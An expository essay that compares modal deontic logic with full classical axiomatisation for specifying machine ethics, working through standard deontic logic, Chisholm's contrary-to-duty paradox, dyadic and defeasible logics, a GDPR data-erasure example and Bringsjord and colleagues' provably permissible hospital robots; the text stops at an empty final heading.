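# Modal logic and full axiomatisation as formal languages for specifying machine ethics

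## What has to be specified, and the two kinds of language

Machine ethics is the study of how to build ethical reasoning into machines. One branch works with explicit rules. People decide what a machine must, may and must not do, write the decision in a formal language (one with a fixed grammar and exact rules of inference), and use software to check the machine's choices against what they wrote. They can use two kinds of formal language. One is a modal logic, which has operators such as "necessarily" or "it ought to be that" and rules of inference for them. A logic of obligation, permission and prohibition is called a deontic logic, and most deontic logics are modal. The other is a theory in classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, which has no operator for "ought". Such a theory uses ordinary vocabulary for duties, actions, times and values, and its axioms specify how these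 are related.

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should perform only actions that are provably permissible under a code that humans have chosen and formalised. One of their reasons, that machines could not work directly with natural language, is now obsolete because of language models. They also argued that ethicists state theories and dilemmas declaratively and reason over them with logic, and that logic had a strong record in AI and computer science. Their argument about trust still holds. Tests show only how a program behaved in the cases tried, while a proof covers every case that its premises cover. But the premises need an exact meaning, and a rule such as "do not withhold pain relief from a patient" does not have one yet.

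### One rule, written twice

The rule comes from their hospital example, in which the code classifies withholding pain medication, in a certain context, as impermissible. In a deontic logic it takes one line. Let w stand for the sentence "the robot withholds pain relief from the patient", let O mean "it ought to be that", and let ¬ mean "not":

O¬w

The other moral statuses are defined in terms of O. Something is forbidden if its negation is obligatory (Fp is short for O¬p), permitted if its negation is not obligatory (Pp is short for ¬O¬p), and optional if neither it nor its negation is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme back as far as William of Ockham.

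The line is short because w is a black box. Nothing in it shows which robot, which patient or what hour. The classical version has to open the box:

∀a ∀p ∀t ((Robot(a) ∧ Patient(p) ∧ InCareOf(p, a, t)) → Forbidden(a, withhold(p), t))

In English: for every a, p and t, if a is a robot, p is a patient, and p is in a's care at time t, then withholding pain relief from p is forbidden to a at t. The expression withhold(p) names an action, much as "patient 12" names a person, and Forbidden is a predicate that relates an agent, an action and a time. Classical logic has no rule for Forbidden and none for withholding, so somebody has to write more axioms, for instance this one:

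∀a ∀p ∀t (Does(a, withhold(p), t) ↔ (Needs(p, t) ∧ CanGive(a, p, t) ∧ ¬Gives(a, p, t)))

The formal version settles questions that the English left open, perhaps badly. If a patient needs morphine, a robot counts as withholding it when the robot respects the patient's refusal or delivers the dose a minute late.

The shorter formula ∀a ∀p ∀t ¬Does(a, withhold(p), t) means that no robot ever withholds pain relief. A hospital would want to prove this about a robot's software, but it fails as a premise because it is a prediction, not a rule. If a robot does withhold pain relief, the premises contradict the facts, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, including "the robot did nothing wrong". A rule written with O or Forbidden can still hold when a robot breaks it, so the breach creates no contradiction.

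### Possible worlds and the accessibility relation

Modal logicians usually explain O using possible worlds, an approach that goes back to Saul Kripke's papers of around 1960. A model consists of a set of worlds, a record of which sentences are true at each world, and an accessibility relation, which links each world to others. In the deontic reading, world j is accessible from world i if j is acceptable by the standards of i, so that everything obligatory at i holds at j. Op is true at i if p is true at every world acceptable from i. Pp is true at i if p is true at at least one of those worlds.

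A model with three worlds is enough for the hospital rule.

| World | Robot gives a tablet | Robot gives an injection | Robot withholds relief (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | no | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |

Suppose that only worlds 2 and 3 are acceptable from each of the three worlds. Then O¬w is true at world 1, because w is false at both acceptable worlds. Since w is also true at world 1, the robot breaches its duty there, but the two formulas don't contradict each other. Giving a tablet is optional, because it happens at only one of the acceptable worlds, but giving a tablet or an injection is obligatory.

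According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*, worlds can stand for things such as situations, stages of a process, information states and bare points in a graph. For a ward robot, they could be the states that the ward might be in.

Conditions on the accessibility relation determine which formulas are valid, that is, true at every world of every permitted model. If every world is accessible from itself, "necessarily p" implies p. That suits necessity but would be absurd for obligation, since it would mean that every duty is fulfilled. Ernst Mally's symbolic deontic logic of 1926 had this flaw, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Mally reluctantly accepted the result because it followed from premises that seemed faultless to him. The usual condition for obligation is weaker and requires only that the relation be serial,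 meaning that from each world at least one world is acceptable.

A logician can rank the worlds from better to worse and count the best ones as acceptable, instead of stipulating which worlds are acceptable. Provided that there are always best worlds, both approaches give the same logic for plain obligations. The ranking is useful for conditional duties, where the best worlds are out of reach and the second-best must be chosen.

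### The axioms and rules of SDL

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the logic of these serial models, and a close relative of the system that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. It has three kinds of axiom and two rules:

- every tautology of propositional logic, such as p ∨ ¬p;
- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq);
- D: Op → ¬O¬p;
- modus ponens: if p and p → q are theorems, so is q;
- necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is Op.

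By axiom K, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, if it ought to be that the robot records the dose if it gives morphine, and it ought to be that the robot gives morphine, then it ought to be that the robot records the dose. Axiom D rules out conflicts of duty. It is valid because of seriality, which means that every world has at least one world acceptable from it. If Op and O¬p were both true at some world, p would have to be both true and false at any world acceptable from it.

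Necessitation is the easiest rule to misuse. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, write it as p/Op, a compact form common among logicians that other readers can misread as allowing them to infer "p ought to be so" from "p is so". The rule applies only if p is already a theorem, a restriction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* states in its version for necessity. The hospital table shows why this matters. At world 1 the robot withholds relief, so w is true there, but w is false at worlds 2 and 3, so Ow is false. Necessitation preserves truth at all worlds of all models, but not truth at a single world.

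The danger is practical because a specification needs non-moral facts as well as rules. If a programmer adds "patient 12 is in pain" as an axiom of the logic, it becomes a theorem, and necessitation then yields that patient 12 ought to be in pain. The remedy is to assert such facts only of the actual world. In their software, Benzmüller and colleagues distinguish between a formula holding at all worlds and holding at the actual world, which a constant names.

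General laws cause more difficulty. Let m be "the robot gives morphine" and s "the patient's breathing slows", and suppose that m → s holds at every world, including ideal ones, because morphine has the same effect whether or not people act morally. Necessitation gives O(m → s), and K turns this into Om → Os, so if the robot ought to give morphine, it ought to be that the patient's breathing slows. This derivation applies the rules correctly. The result follows because "ought" in SDL means "true at all acceptable worlds", and side effects occur in those worlds too. Many deontic logicians treat SDL as a benchmark rather than a finished logic of obligation because of results like this and the worse problems with duties that arise from the breach of another duty.

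### Classical theories, first-order and higher-order

A classical theory consists of a vocabulary and a set of axioms. The vocabulary (also called a "signature") lists the predicates, functions and names. For a hospital, Bringsjord and colleagues suggest predicates such as Medication, Surgical-Procedure and Patient, and the functions of arithmetic. The axioms are sentences in that vocabulary, and whatever follows from them by classical logic belongs to the theory. The theory includes possible worlds only if its author adds them as another sort of object.

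First-order logic allows "for all" and "there is" over individuals only. This is less narrow than it sounds, because the author decides what counts as an individual: the pain-relief axiom above quantifies over moments, and it could as easily quantify over actions. The limit shows in moral principles that generalise over properties. Take the principle that a robot owes the same to patients who are alike in every medically relevant respect:

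∀p ∀q (∀F (Relevant(F) → (F(p) ↔ F(q))) → ∀a ∀t (Forbidden(a, withhold(p), t) ↔ Forbidden(a, withhold(q), t)))

The variable F ranges over properties of patients, and Relevant is a property of properties. In first-order logic, one can either list the relevant properties one by one or treat properties as individuals and add axioms for them. Higher-order logic (HOL) allows the sentence as written.

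The version of HOL that Benzmüller and colleagues use goes back to Alonzo Church. Every expression has a type. There is a type for individuals, a type for truth values, and, for any two types, a type of functions from one to the other. A property of individuals is then a function from individuals to truth values, and Relevant is a function from such properties to truth values. The types prevent a property from applying to itself, which is how HOL avoids the paradoxes that made earlier logics of properties inconsistent. There are only two truth values, so a predicate Obligatory that applied directly to truth values could not distinguish one true sentence from another. Authors who want obligation to apply to propositions therefore often treat a proposition as a property of worlds, which allows modal logic to be expressed in HOL.

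### Three things called axiomatisation

The word "axiomatise" covers three jobs in this literature, and it is easy to take one for another.

Axioms for a logic, such as K and D, fix how an operator behaves whatever the subject matter. Axioms for a domain state non-moral facts. Bringsjord and colleagues divide these into general truths about time, events and actions (for instance, that "later than" is transitive) and particulars such as the floor plan of the hospital where the robot works. Axioms for a moral theory state what is obligatory, good or forbidden, and why. They may form a short code for one ward, or a complete ethical theory from which that code should follow.

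Benzmüller and colleagues organise their system, LogiKEy, in a similar way, with layers for the logic, the ethical or legal theory, and applications. They call the middle layer a "domain theory", which shows that the terms are not used consistently. The layers depend on each other in both directions, so an application that goes wrong may call for a change in the moral theory or the underlying logic.

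The *Modal Logic* entry at Encyclopedia.com gives a technical test for separating the logic from the rest. The entry defines a theory as containing the tautologies and being closed under modus ponens. A logic is also closed under substitution, so replacing a letter throughout a theorem with any sentence produces another theorem. D passes this test because it holds whatever the subject, but "Patient 12 is in pain" does not pass.

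With these jobs apart, the difference between the two kinds of language is easy to state. A modal specification puts the rules for "ought" into the logic. A full axiomatisation puts them among the premises. In SDL, the principle that duties never conflict comes with the operator, and an author who believes in genuine moral dilemmas has to change the logic and perhaps the software too. In a classical theory the same principle is a line that somebody wrote:

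∀a ∀x ∀t ¬(Obligatory(a, x, t) ∧ Forbidden(a, x, t))

The theory's author can delete, restrict or defend the axiom that rules out conflicts, and any proof that relies on it will list it among its premises. But if the author forgets to include it, the theory allows conflicts, because no rule of classical logic excludes them.

The border is less sharp than this suggests. Stig Kanger and Alan Anderson independently showed how to derive SDL from a plain logic of necessity. Kanger's version adds one constant, d, for "all normative demands are met", and one axiom, that d is possible. "It ought to be that p" becomes an abbreviation for "necessarily, if d then p". The formulas of SDL's own language that can then be proved are exactly the theorems of SDL. Most of what SDL builds into its "ought" operator is now stated in a definition and an axiom. The choice of a logic for necessity still matters.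 Adding the harmless-looking axiom that whatever is necessary is true makes O(Op → p), "it ought to be that duties are fulfilled", a theorem, which it is not in SDL.

### What the software does

A theorem prover is a program that searches for, or checks, a proof that a statement follows from given premises. Automated provers search without human guidance. In an interactive prover, such as Isabelle/HOL, a person guides the proof and the program checks each step, often using automated provers to fill the gaps. In the hospital example, the premises would be the code, the general axioms and the facts of the ward, and the statement might be that withholding relief from patient 12 at noon is forbidden.

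A model finder looks for a situation in which given statements are all true. If it finds one for the premises, they are consistent. If it finds one for the premises together with the negation of a conjecture, the conjecture does not follow from the premises, and the situation often suggests which premises are missing. Failing to find a model proves little in HOL. Benzmüller and colleagues note that the available finders return only finite models, and a counterexample may need an infinite one.

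In model checking, the engineer instead supplies a model of the system, with its states and the possible steps between them, and a formula such as "whenever a dose is due, a dose follows". The program searches the model exhaustively and either confirms that the formula holds or produces a run of the system in which the formula fails. The result applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate.

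A logic is decidable if some procedure always ends with a correct yes or no on whether a formula is valid. Propositional SDL is decidable. First-order logic and HOL are not, although both have decidable fragments. In practice, a prover may run on without an answer, and the user cannot tell whether a proof is a minute away or does not exist. (How long a decidable question takes is a separate matter, and the answer can still be "too long".)

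### Three standards of comparison

Expressiveness concerns what a language can state. Its limits can be easy to miss, as in a program that Dennis and Perea del Olmo describe in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*. They used a logic whose rules admit exceptions, with an "ought" that takes an agent and an action, to formalise the case of Mrs A., an 88-year-old with severe anaemia who refuses an examination. Under one of their rules, whoever ought to examine a patient ought to obtain consent. Given the medical facts and nothing about consent, the program concluded that the doctor ought to obtain consent, examine her, treat her and consult her next of kin. Each conclusion is defensible, but the language could not represent time or sequence, so the output did not place consent before the examination or make the duty to examine depend on her answer. They considered making consent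 a condition of the duty to examine, but they would then have needed a separate rule about asking for it, and would have lost the idea that the duty to examine creates the duty to ask.

Verifiability concerns which questions about a specification a tool can answer, and whether a person can follow the answer. More expressive languages are harder to verify because they tend to be undecidable. To keep proofs readable, Bringsjord and colleagues insist on natural deduction, in which a proof works from suppositions, as mathematicians' proofs do. They argue that humans have to oversee the reasoning, and that most cannot read the output of provers that use resolution, a more mechanical method.

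Implementation concerns who builds the software, from what parts, and where it sits in the machine. Benzmüller and colleagues describe a separate ethical reasoner that assesses the actions an AI planner suggests before the machine carries them out. They reuse existing HOL provers because, they warn, writing a purpose-built prover for an ambitious deontic logic is tedious and takes expertise. Their case studies support the claim that undecidability often does not hinder experiments, but this evidence applies to designers, who can wait or rephrase the question, and a robot at a bedside has less time.

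None of the three standards establishes whether the specification is right. A proof shows that an action conforms to the premises, but people choose those premises. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge this. They express no preference among ethical theories, and would let a hospital combine a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers with a deontological one for mercy killing. The specification must also be faithful, meaning that its formulas agree with the intended principle. If a robot governed by the two pain-relief axioms from the beginning injects morphine into a patient who has refused it, the robot has not withheld pain relief. Unless another axiom mentions refusal, a prover can still confirm that the robot kept the rule, and a model finder can still confirm that the axioms are consistent.

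## Duties that arise when another duty is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies because somebody has broken another duty. Examples include duties to apologise, pay a fine or erase data that should never have been collected. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that even a robot that performs only permitted actions and meets all its obligations will work alongside people, who sometimes fail to meet theirs, and that the robot must then reason about a situation its code was meant to exclude. They illustrate the difficulty with a hospital version of a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963.

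### The surgeon who does not operate

Jones, a surgeon, ought to perform a lifesaving operation. It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he is going to. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. He doesn't operate. These four sentences are plainly consistent. Let s stand for "Jones operates" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to operate". A natural translation into SDL gives four premises, and a contradiction follows in six steps:

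1. Os (premise)
2. O(s → t) (premise)
3. ¬s → O¬t (premise)
4. ¬s (premise)
5. O(s → t) → (Os → Ot) (axiom K)
6. Os → Ot (modus ponens, from 2 and 5)
7. Ot (modus ponens, from 1 and 6)
8. O¬t (modus ponens, from 3 and 4)
9. Ot → ¬O¬t (axiom D)
10. ¬O¬t (modus ponens, from 7 and 9), which contradicts line 8

Since everything follows from a contradiction, a robot reasoning from these premises could prove any action permissible.

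In the translation of the two conditional duties, the O covers the whole conditional in line 2 but only the consequent in line 3. Making the two forms match or swapping them removes the contradiction, but either change creates another problem.

| If he operates, he tells | If he doesn't, he doesn't tell | Consistent? | Result for telling | Redundant premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(s → t) | ¬s → O¬t | no | everything follows | – |
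| O(s → t) | O(¬s → ¬t) | yes | Ot | O(¬s → ¬t) |
| s → Ot | ¬s → O¬t | yes | O¬t | s → Ot |
| s → Ot | O(¬s → ¬t) | yes | none | both |

O(¬s → ¬t) is redundant because it follows from Os. The formula s → (¬s → ¬t) is a tautology, so necessitation gives O(s → (¬s → ¬t)), and K then lets us derive O(¬s → ¬t) from Os. The same argument proves O(¬s → t), so this reading gives no guidance about what to do if Jones fails to operate. The formula s → Ot is redundant because it follows from ¬s, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true in classical logic. In English, none of the four sentences follows from the others.

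Two patterns of inference underlie the choice of translation. Factual detachment, which produced line 8, derives an unconditional duty from a conditional duty and the fact that its condition holds. Deontic detachment, which produced line 7, derives an unconditional duty from a conditional duty and a duty to fulfil its condition. Both look reasonable, but Chisholm's example shows that SDL can't have both. Herrestad (1996), in *Is modal logic necessary or to be desired for expert systems*, reported that logicians still had no agreed principles for the two patterns 33 years after Chisholm's paper, a situation known as "the Scandal of Deontic Logic". He attributed this to how few people work on the problem and how much their intuitions differ.

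SDL has many other paradoxes. For instance, if a letter ought to be posted, then it ought to be posted or burnt. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum argue in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems* that people who specify software can tolerate these paradoxes. If O means only "ideally", the letter example is harmless, since every world where the letter is posted is also one where it is posted or burnt. They make an exception for Chisholm's paradox because its pattern is very common in engineering: there should be no error; if there is an error, there should be a warning; if there is no error, there should be no warning; there is an error. A language that can't handle these four sentences together can't specify a fault-tolerant system.

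### Ranking the worlds

Dyadic deontic logic replaces the one-place operator O with a two-place one. O(A/B) means that A is obligatory given B, and it is true when A holds at all the best worlds where B holds. The best B-worlds are those at least as good as every other B-world. The unconditional duty OA is short for O(A/⊤), where ⊤ is a sentence true at every world.

For the surgeon, four worlds are enough.

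| Rank | Jones operates | Jones tells the patient he will |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 (worst) | no | yes |

The best world overall is one where Jones operates, so Os is true. In the best world where he operates he tells the patient, so O(t/s) is true, and in the best world where he doesn't operate he doesn't tell, so O(¬t/¬s) is true. If the actual world is ranked third or fourth, ¬s is also true. The four premises are therefore consistent. They are also independent. If the bottom two worlds swap places, O(¬t/¬s) becomes false and the other three premises stay true. If the top two swap, only O(t/s) becomes false.

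The ranking does not settle what Jones should do next. Ot is still true in this model, because he tells the patient in the best world. O(¬t/¬s) is also true, but O¬t does not follow from it and the fact that Jones doesn't operate, because deontic detachment is valid in this logic and factual detachment is not. The user has to look up the duty whose condition describes the present situation.

Suppose it is settled that Jones won't operate, so the model contains no world where he does. Then ¬s and ⊤ hold at exactly the same worlds, and O(¬t/¬s) is equivalent to O¬t. Os can be true only if no world counts as best, and in that case everything is obligatory. The model yields an instruction Jones can follow, but it no longer represents that he ought to have operated.

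Benzmüller and colleagues describe one version, Lennart Åqvist's system E, in the most detail. It places no conditions on the ranking, and it is decidable. One of its axioms, O(B/B), means only that the best B-worlds are B-worlds, though it looks alarming in English ("given that you steal, you ought to steal").

### Unlawfully processed data

Benzmüller and colleagues tested SDL and system E on an example from data protection. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that personal data be processed lawfully, for example with consent. If the data have been processed unlawfully, whoever controls them must erase them without delay. To these rules the researchers add a duty to keep lawfully processed data, which comes from outside the regulation, for example from a contract with a customer. They also assume that some data have been processed unlawfully.

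Their file contains two people, Mary and Peter, and two data items. Item d1 belongs to Peter, who is European, and the GDPR protects the data of Europeans. Writing P(d) for "d is protected", L(d) for "d is processed lawfully" and E(d) for "d is erased", the SDL version has these rules:

- ∀d (P(d) → O L(d))
- ∀d ((P(d) ∧ ¬L(d)) → O E(d))
- ∀d O((P(d) ∧ L(d)) → ¬E(d))

The rules hold at every world, while ¬L(d1) holds only at the actual one. For system E they rewrote all three with the dyadic operator:

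- ∀d O(L(d) / P(d))
- ∀d O(E(d) / P(d) ∧ ¬L(d))
- ∀d O(¬E(d) / P(d) ∧ L(d))

They then put questions to the automated provers connected to Isabelle/HOL and to its model finder, Nitpick.

| Question | SDL | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Do the premises have a model? | Nitpick found none | Nitpick found one |
| Does a contradiction follow? | proved within milliseconds | provers timed out |
| Ought d1 to be erased? | proved | not asked |
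| Ought d1 to be kept? | proved | not asked |
| Ought Mary to be killed? | proved | Nitpick found a countermodel |

The proof about Mary in SDL does not list axiom D among its premises, although the proof of the contradiction does. Dropping D would therefore make the premises consistent, but the conclusion about Mary would still follow. Without D, a duty to erase and a duty to keep can coexist, but K and necessitation combine them into a duty to do both, and every other duty follows from that impossible duty.

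The failure in SDL also depends on how the rules are written. The rule about keeping data has its O outside the conditional, and the rule about erasing has it inside. If both had it inside, SDL would be consistent on this example and would yield the duty to erase d1. The rule about keeping data would not be redundant, because it applies at all worlds and the unlawful processing is a fact about one of them. But this version has a subtler flaw. SDL combines the duty to process lawfully with the duty to erase, so in every world acceptable from the actual one, d1 is both processed lawfully and erased. These supposedly ideal worlds therefore contain a breach of the rule about keeping data.

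The system E run did not test whether there is an unconditional duty to keep d1 or to erase it, which a data controller would want to know, but the semantics settles both questions. Since d1 is protected at every world, it is processed lawfully in the best worlds overall, and in those worlds it is kept. The unconditional duty to keep d1 is therefore provable in system E, and the unconditional duty to erase it is not. A compliance program that used the SDL form of the query, "ought d1 to be erased?", would get the wrong advice. It has to query what is obligatory given that d1 is protected and has been processed unlawfully, and then the answer is to erase it. Dyadic logic prevents the contradiction, but somebody still has to program the step from the facts to the right condition.

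### Violation as an ordinary fact

The alternative is to drop the operator and put violation into the vocabulary. Alan Anderson proposed in 1958 to use a constant V, meaning that something bad has happened, and to define "it ought to be that p" as "necessarily, if not p, then V". This is Kanger's definition turned round, with V for "some normative demand is not met". If "necessarily" means "at every world", the whole definition fits into first-order logic with worlds as individuals:

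∀w (¬p(w) → V(w))

Meyer and colleagues show why this agrees with SDL. A world is acceptable when V is false there, so p holds at every acceptable world exactly when V is true at every world where p is false. Axiom D becomes the assumption that V is false at some world. One difference from SDL is that the same worlds are acceptable from every world, so "it ought to be that it ought to be that p" is equivalent to "it ought to be that p".

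The quantifier over worlds is necessary. If ¬p → V were about the actual world alone, it would be true whenever p was true, so everything that happened would be obligatory.

On the data example, a single V fails. One rule makes every world where protected data are processed unlawfully a V-world. A second rule, that a world is a V-world if the data are processed unlawfully and not erased, follows from this and adds nothing. Meyer and colleagues found the same problem in a puzzle by James Forrester, in which murder is forbidden but a murderer ought at least to murder gently. If murder already leads to V, so does murder without gentleness. They solve it by numbering the violations, so that an ungentle murderer is guilty of two offences. Applied to the data, this gives:

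- ∀w ∀d ((P(d, w) ∧ ¬L(d, w)) → V1(d, w))
- ∀w ∀d ((P(d, w) ∧ ¬L(d, w) ∧ ¬E(d, w)) → V2(d, w))
- ∀w ∀d ((P(d, w) ∧ L(d, w) ∧ E(d, w)) → V3(d, w))

If we add that d1 is protected and that its controller has processed it unlawfully, and let w range over the possible futures, then every w contains violation V1. Those in which the controller leaves the data in place also contain V2. The rules are consistent, none follows from the others, and the original breach stays on record while the controller decides how to respond.

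The theory's author also has to add a ranking of the violations and an axiom that makes these the only ways to commit one. The rules are one-way implications, so without the axiom a prover cannot show that a course of action is free of violations. Without the ranking, it cannot choose between conflicting duties. If a tax law made it an offence to erase the same data, the prover would derive a violation whether the data were erased or kept, and would recommend neither.

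Meyer and colleagues also use numbering, in a modal logic with several obligation operators, O₁, O₂ and so on, each tied to its own standard. O₁p and O₂¬p can both be true, but O₁p and O₁¬p cannot.

They also represent time using dynamic logic, a modal logic for reasoning about programs, in which [α]p means that p holds after action α. An action is forbidden if it leads to a violation, so Fα is short for [α]V. *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, Meyer's retrospective on this system, also starts from Anderson's constant. The data example becomes easy, because the duty to keep arises after lawful processing and the duty to erase after unlawful processing, and the two never hold in the same state. The Jones example is harder, because he has to tell the patient before he operates, when it is still open whether he will. Meyer and colleagues handle such cases by forbidding sequences of actions. Jones must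 not stay silent and then operate, or announce the operation and then not perform it. They concede that this differs somewhat from the English wording. Such cases also occur in practice. They find duties to act before, during and after another action in the procedures of overseas trade, where a seller, a carrier and two banks exchange goods, money and a document of ownership.

### Whether "ought" needs an operator

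If a violation can be an ordinary fact, what is a deontic operator for? Researchers in law and computer science debated this in the 1980s and 1990s while building expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. Herrestad noted that leading figures in the field called deontic logic desirable or even required, but he could find no legal expert system that made serious use of it. One of those figures, Richard Susskind, had left it out of his own program.

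Marek Sergot defended leaving out deontic logic because much of the law defines things rather than commanding them. His group at Imperial College London had formalised the British Nationality Act as rules for who counts as a citizen, without using "ought". Trevor Bench-Capon added that such systems serve junior officials, who check whether conditions are met and are not supposed to consider breaking their own duties. Where violations need not be considered, a formalisation does not have to distinguish what must be the case from what is the case.

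Andrew Jones and Sergot later turned this into a criterion for when a system needs deontic logic. On their account, normative reasoning deals with the difference between what actually happens and what ideally should. A library program can prevent that difference by refusing to register a loan once the borrower has reached her limit, which they call regimentation, and it then needs no deontic logic. But regimentation may be impossible to guarantee, because hardware and software fail, or unwanted, because the librarian sees good reason to lend one more book. In either case, the system must be able to represent the broken rule and what follows from breaking it.

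Roel Wieringa and John-Jules Meyer reached much the same view by studying databases. A hard constraint describes what cannot happen in the world, so a record that breaks it is an error in the data. A soft constraint describes what should not happen but can, such as an overdue book or an overdrawn account. A database that rejected every record of such violations would be useless, because part of its purpose is to track them.

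This argument shows convincingly that a specification needs some way to represent a breach, but not that it needs modal operators, since numbered violation predicates can also do this. Herrestad accepts that there are alternatives, comparing modal logic to wings, which are one way to fly but not the only way. He defends modal logic as useful, and one of the uses he describes doesn't depend on violation. Combining "ought" with an operator for "sees to it that" makes it possible to list every consistent position a person can be in towards a single state of affairs. There are seven positions for one person, 35 for two people, and 127 when their joint actions are included. Someone who drafts regulations or sets access rights on a computer system can use the list to find out what a rule has left open.

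Regimentation solves only part of the problem for a hospital robot. Its designers may be able to block all of the robot's own impermissible actions, but they can't block Jones's, so a robot that hands him his instruments needs some representation of what he ought to have done.

### Exceptions and conflicts

A robot can depart from a rule without violating it if the rule has an exception. For example, a robot does nothing wrong by withholding morphine from a patient who refuses it. Exceptions are hard to handle in SDL and first-order logic because both are monotonic, which means that whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. If the premises imply that the robot ought to give patient 12 morphine, adding "patient 12 has refused" cannot withdraw that conclusion, and adding a rule that refusal cancels the duty only produces a contradiction. The original rule's author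 has to rewrite it instead, adding "unless the patient refuses", then "or is allergic", and so on. The robot then cannot act until it has proved that the patient has not refused, is not allergic and falls under no other exception.

Dyadic deontic logic appears to do better. "Give relief, given pain" and "don't give relief, given pain and refusal" are consistent in system E, and Benzmüller and colleagues list support for duties with exceptions among the merits of Åqvist's logic. But under the ranking of worlds, these two duties imply that, given pain, the patient ought not to refuse. The robot gives relief in the best worlds where the patient is in pain, but not in the best worlds where the patient is in pain and refuses, so none of the best pain worlds can contain a refusal. A refusal that was meant to be an exception to the robot's duty therefore counts as a breach of duty, this time by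 the patient.

Duties can also conflict, as when an agent has a duty to keep a promise and a duty to break it to save a life. SDL rules out such conflicts, and a first-order theory that allows them can include both duties but does not determine which to follow. Using a priority rule to override the less important duty requires withdrawing a conclusion, which neither logic allows.

Non-monotonic logics allow a conclusion to be withdrawn when new information arrives. Raymond Reiter's default logic adds rules of the form "if A holds, and nothing contradicts B, conclude C". With A as "the patient is in pain", B as "the patient has not refused" and C as "give relief", the robot may conclude that it ought to give relief as long as nothing indicates a refusal. When two defaults conflict, the theory can have two sets of conclusions, called extensions, each consistent on its own. One can accept only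 the conclusions found in both, or rank the defaults to select one extension. The philosopher John Horty has based a theory of moral reasons on default logic.

Defeasible deontic logics apply the same idea to a language that already has an "ought". In *Agents and Norms*, Prakken describes his 1994 method as combining any deontic logic with any non-monotonic logic. The previous section's program for the case of Mrs A. belongs to this family. According to Meyer and colleagues, some of the earliest work on defeasible reasoning was about regulations.

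Logic programming, the third response, has been the most popular in machine ethics for practical reasons, since free and fast software exists. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, take it as common ground that ethical rules tolerate exceptions, and recommend answer set programming, in which a rule can look like this:

give(P) ← in_pain(P), not refused(P)

The "not" means that the program can safely assume refused(P) to be false, even if it cannot prove it. Given only that patient 12 is in pain, the program concludes that the robot should give relief. If we add the fact that patient 12 has refused, the program no longer draws that conclusion. A program can have several answer sets, each a possible solution, or none. If one dose is left for two patients, one answer set may give it to patient 12 and another to patient 13. Dyoub and colleagues report that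 Sergot used this kind of program for a moral dilemma about a group of people with diabetes, writing the duties as conditional commands that other considerations can defeat. He preferred this to an earlier treatment that weighed arguments by the values they promote, which he thought would not scale.

Rules that can be overridden make it easy to treat a violation as an exception, which is the opposite of system E's mistake. Herrestad found this problem in a logic program for obligations that Sergot had sketched in 1982. The program could probably represent a broken duty and its consequences without contradiction, but only because the conditions for the duty no longer held once somebody had violated it. The duty therefore disappeared, leaving no violation for which anyone could later be blamed.

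Assuming what cannot be proved also makes the program's conclusions depend on the record being complete, which a robot can't establish by logic. If nobody has entered patient 12's refusal, the program will recommend morphine, and its reasoning will be correct. Such conclusions are non-monotonic, meaning that new facts can overturn them, whereas a proof in a monotonic logic that the robot ought to give the injection would still hold whatever facts were learned later.

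## Two robots in an intensive care unit

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a robot to have that lasting kind of proof before it did anything that mattered. If the prover can't determine whether an action is permissible under the code that people have chosen, the robot suspends its work while human overseers resolve the question with an interactive prover. The researchers tried this on a story about an intensive care unit in 2020, then fourteen years away.

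### What an agent ought to do

SDL has no agents or actions. Bringsjord and colleagues want to express what R1 ought to do, not how things ought to be. They therefore reject an obvious repair, the Meinong-Chisholm analysis, which adds an operator for "R1 sees to it that" and puts O in front of it to give "it ought to be that R1 sees to it that the patient gets a full dose". What R1 ought to do can differ from what ought to be. Suppose R1 has to decide how much morphine to give while a nurse, out of its sight, decides whether to give some too. The numbers are the values of the outcomes.

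| | Nurse gives a dose | Nurse gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| R1 gives a full dose | 0 | 10 |
| R1 gives half a dose | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is worth 10, and R1 gives a full dose in it, so by SDL's standard it ought to be that R1 gives a full dose. But R1 doesn't control the nurse, and if she gives a dose as well, the patient gets too much.

The researchers therefore used a logic of agency that John Horty published in 2001. Its worlds are the possible outcomes of one moment of decision. Each agent's choices divide the worlds into groups (here, rows for R1 and columns for the nurse), and an agent sees to it that P if P is true throughout the group it chooses. Every combination of the agents' choices must be possible, a condition called independence of agents. One choice dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. With finitely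 many choices, an agent ought to see to it that P if P results from every choice that is not dominated by another. Neither of R1's choices dominates the other, so R1 has no duty to give the full dose and ought only to see to it that the patient gets some morphine.

Murakami's *Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (2004) gives axioms for a simplified version of this logic, which Bringsjord and colleagues call MADL. Her slides for a later talk, *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (2007), outline the result. Her grammar allows the "ought" operator only before a formula about what the agent sees to, because she thinks duty makes sense only in connection with action. The axioms are complete, meaning they prove every valid formula, and the logic is decidable.

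Her proof also shows that every consistent formula has a finite model in which all values are 0 or 1. The formulas therefore can't express the difference between a disaster and a nuisance, even though the semantics can assign them different numbers. Murakami concluded in 2004 that the logic does not differ essentially from SDL, and that the paradoxes return. For example, a duty to give morphine still implies a duty to slow the patient's breathing.

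### Four codes and four outcomes

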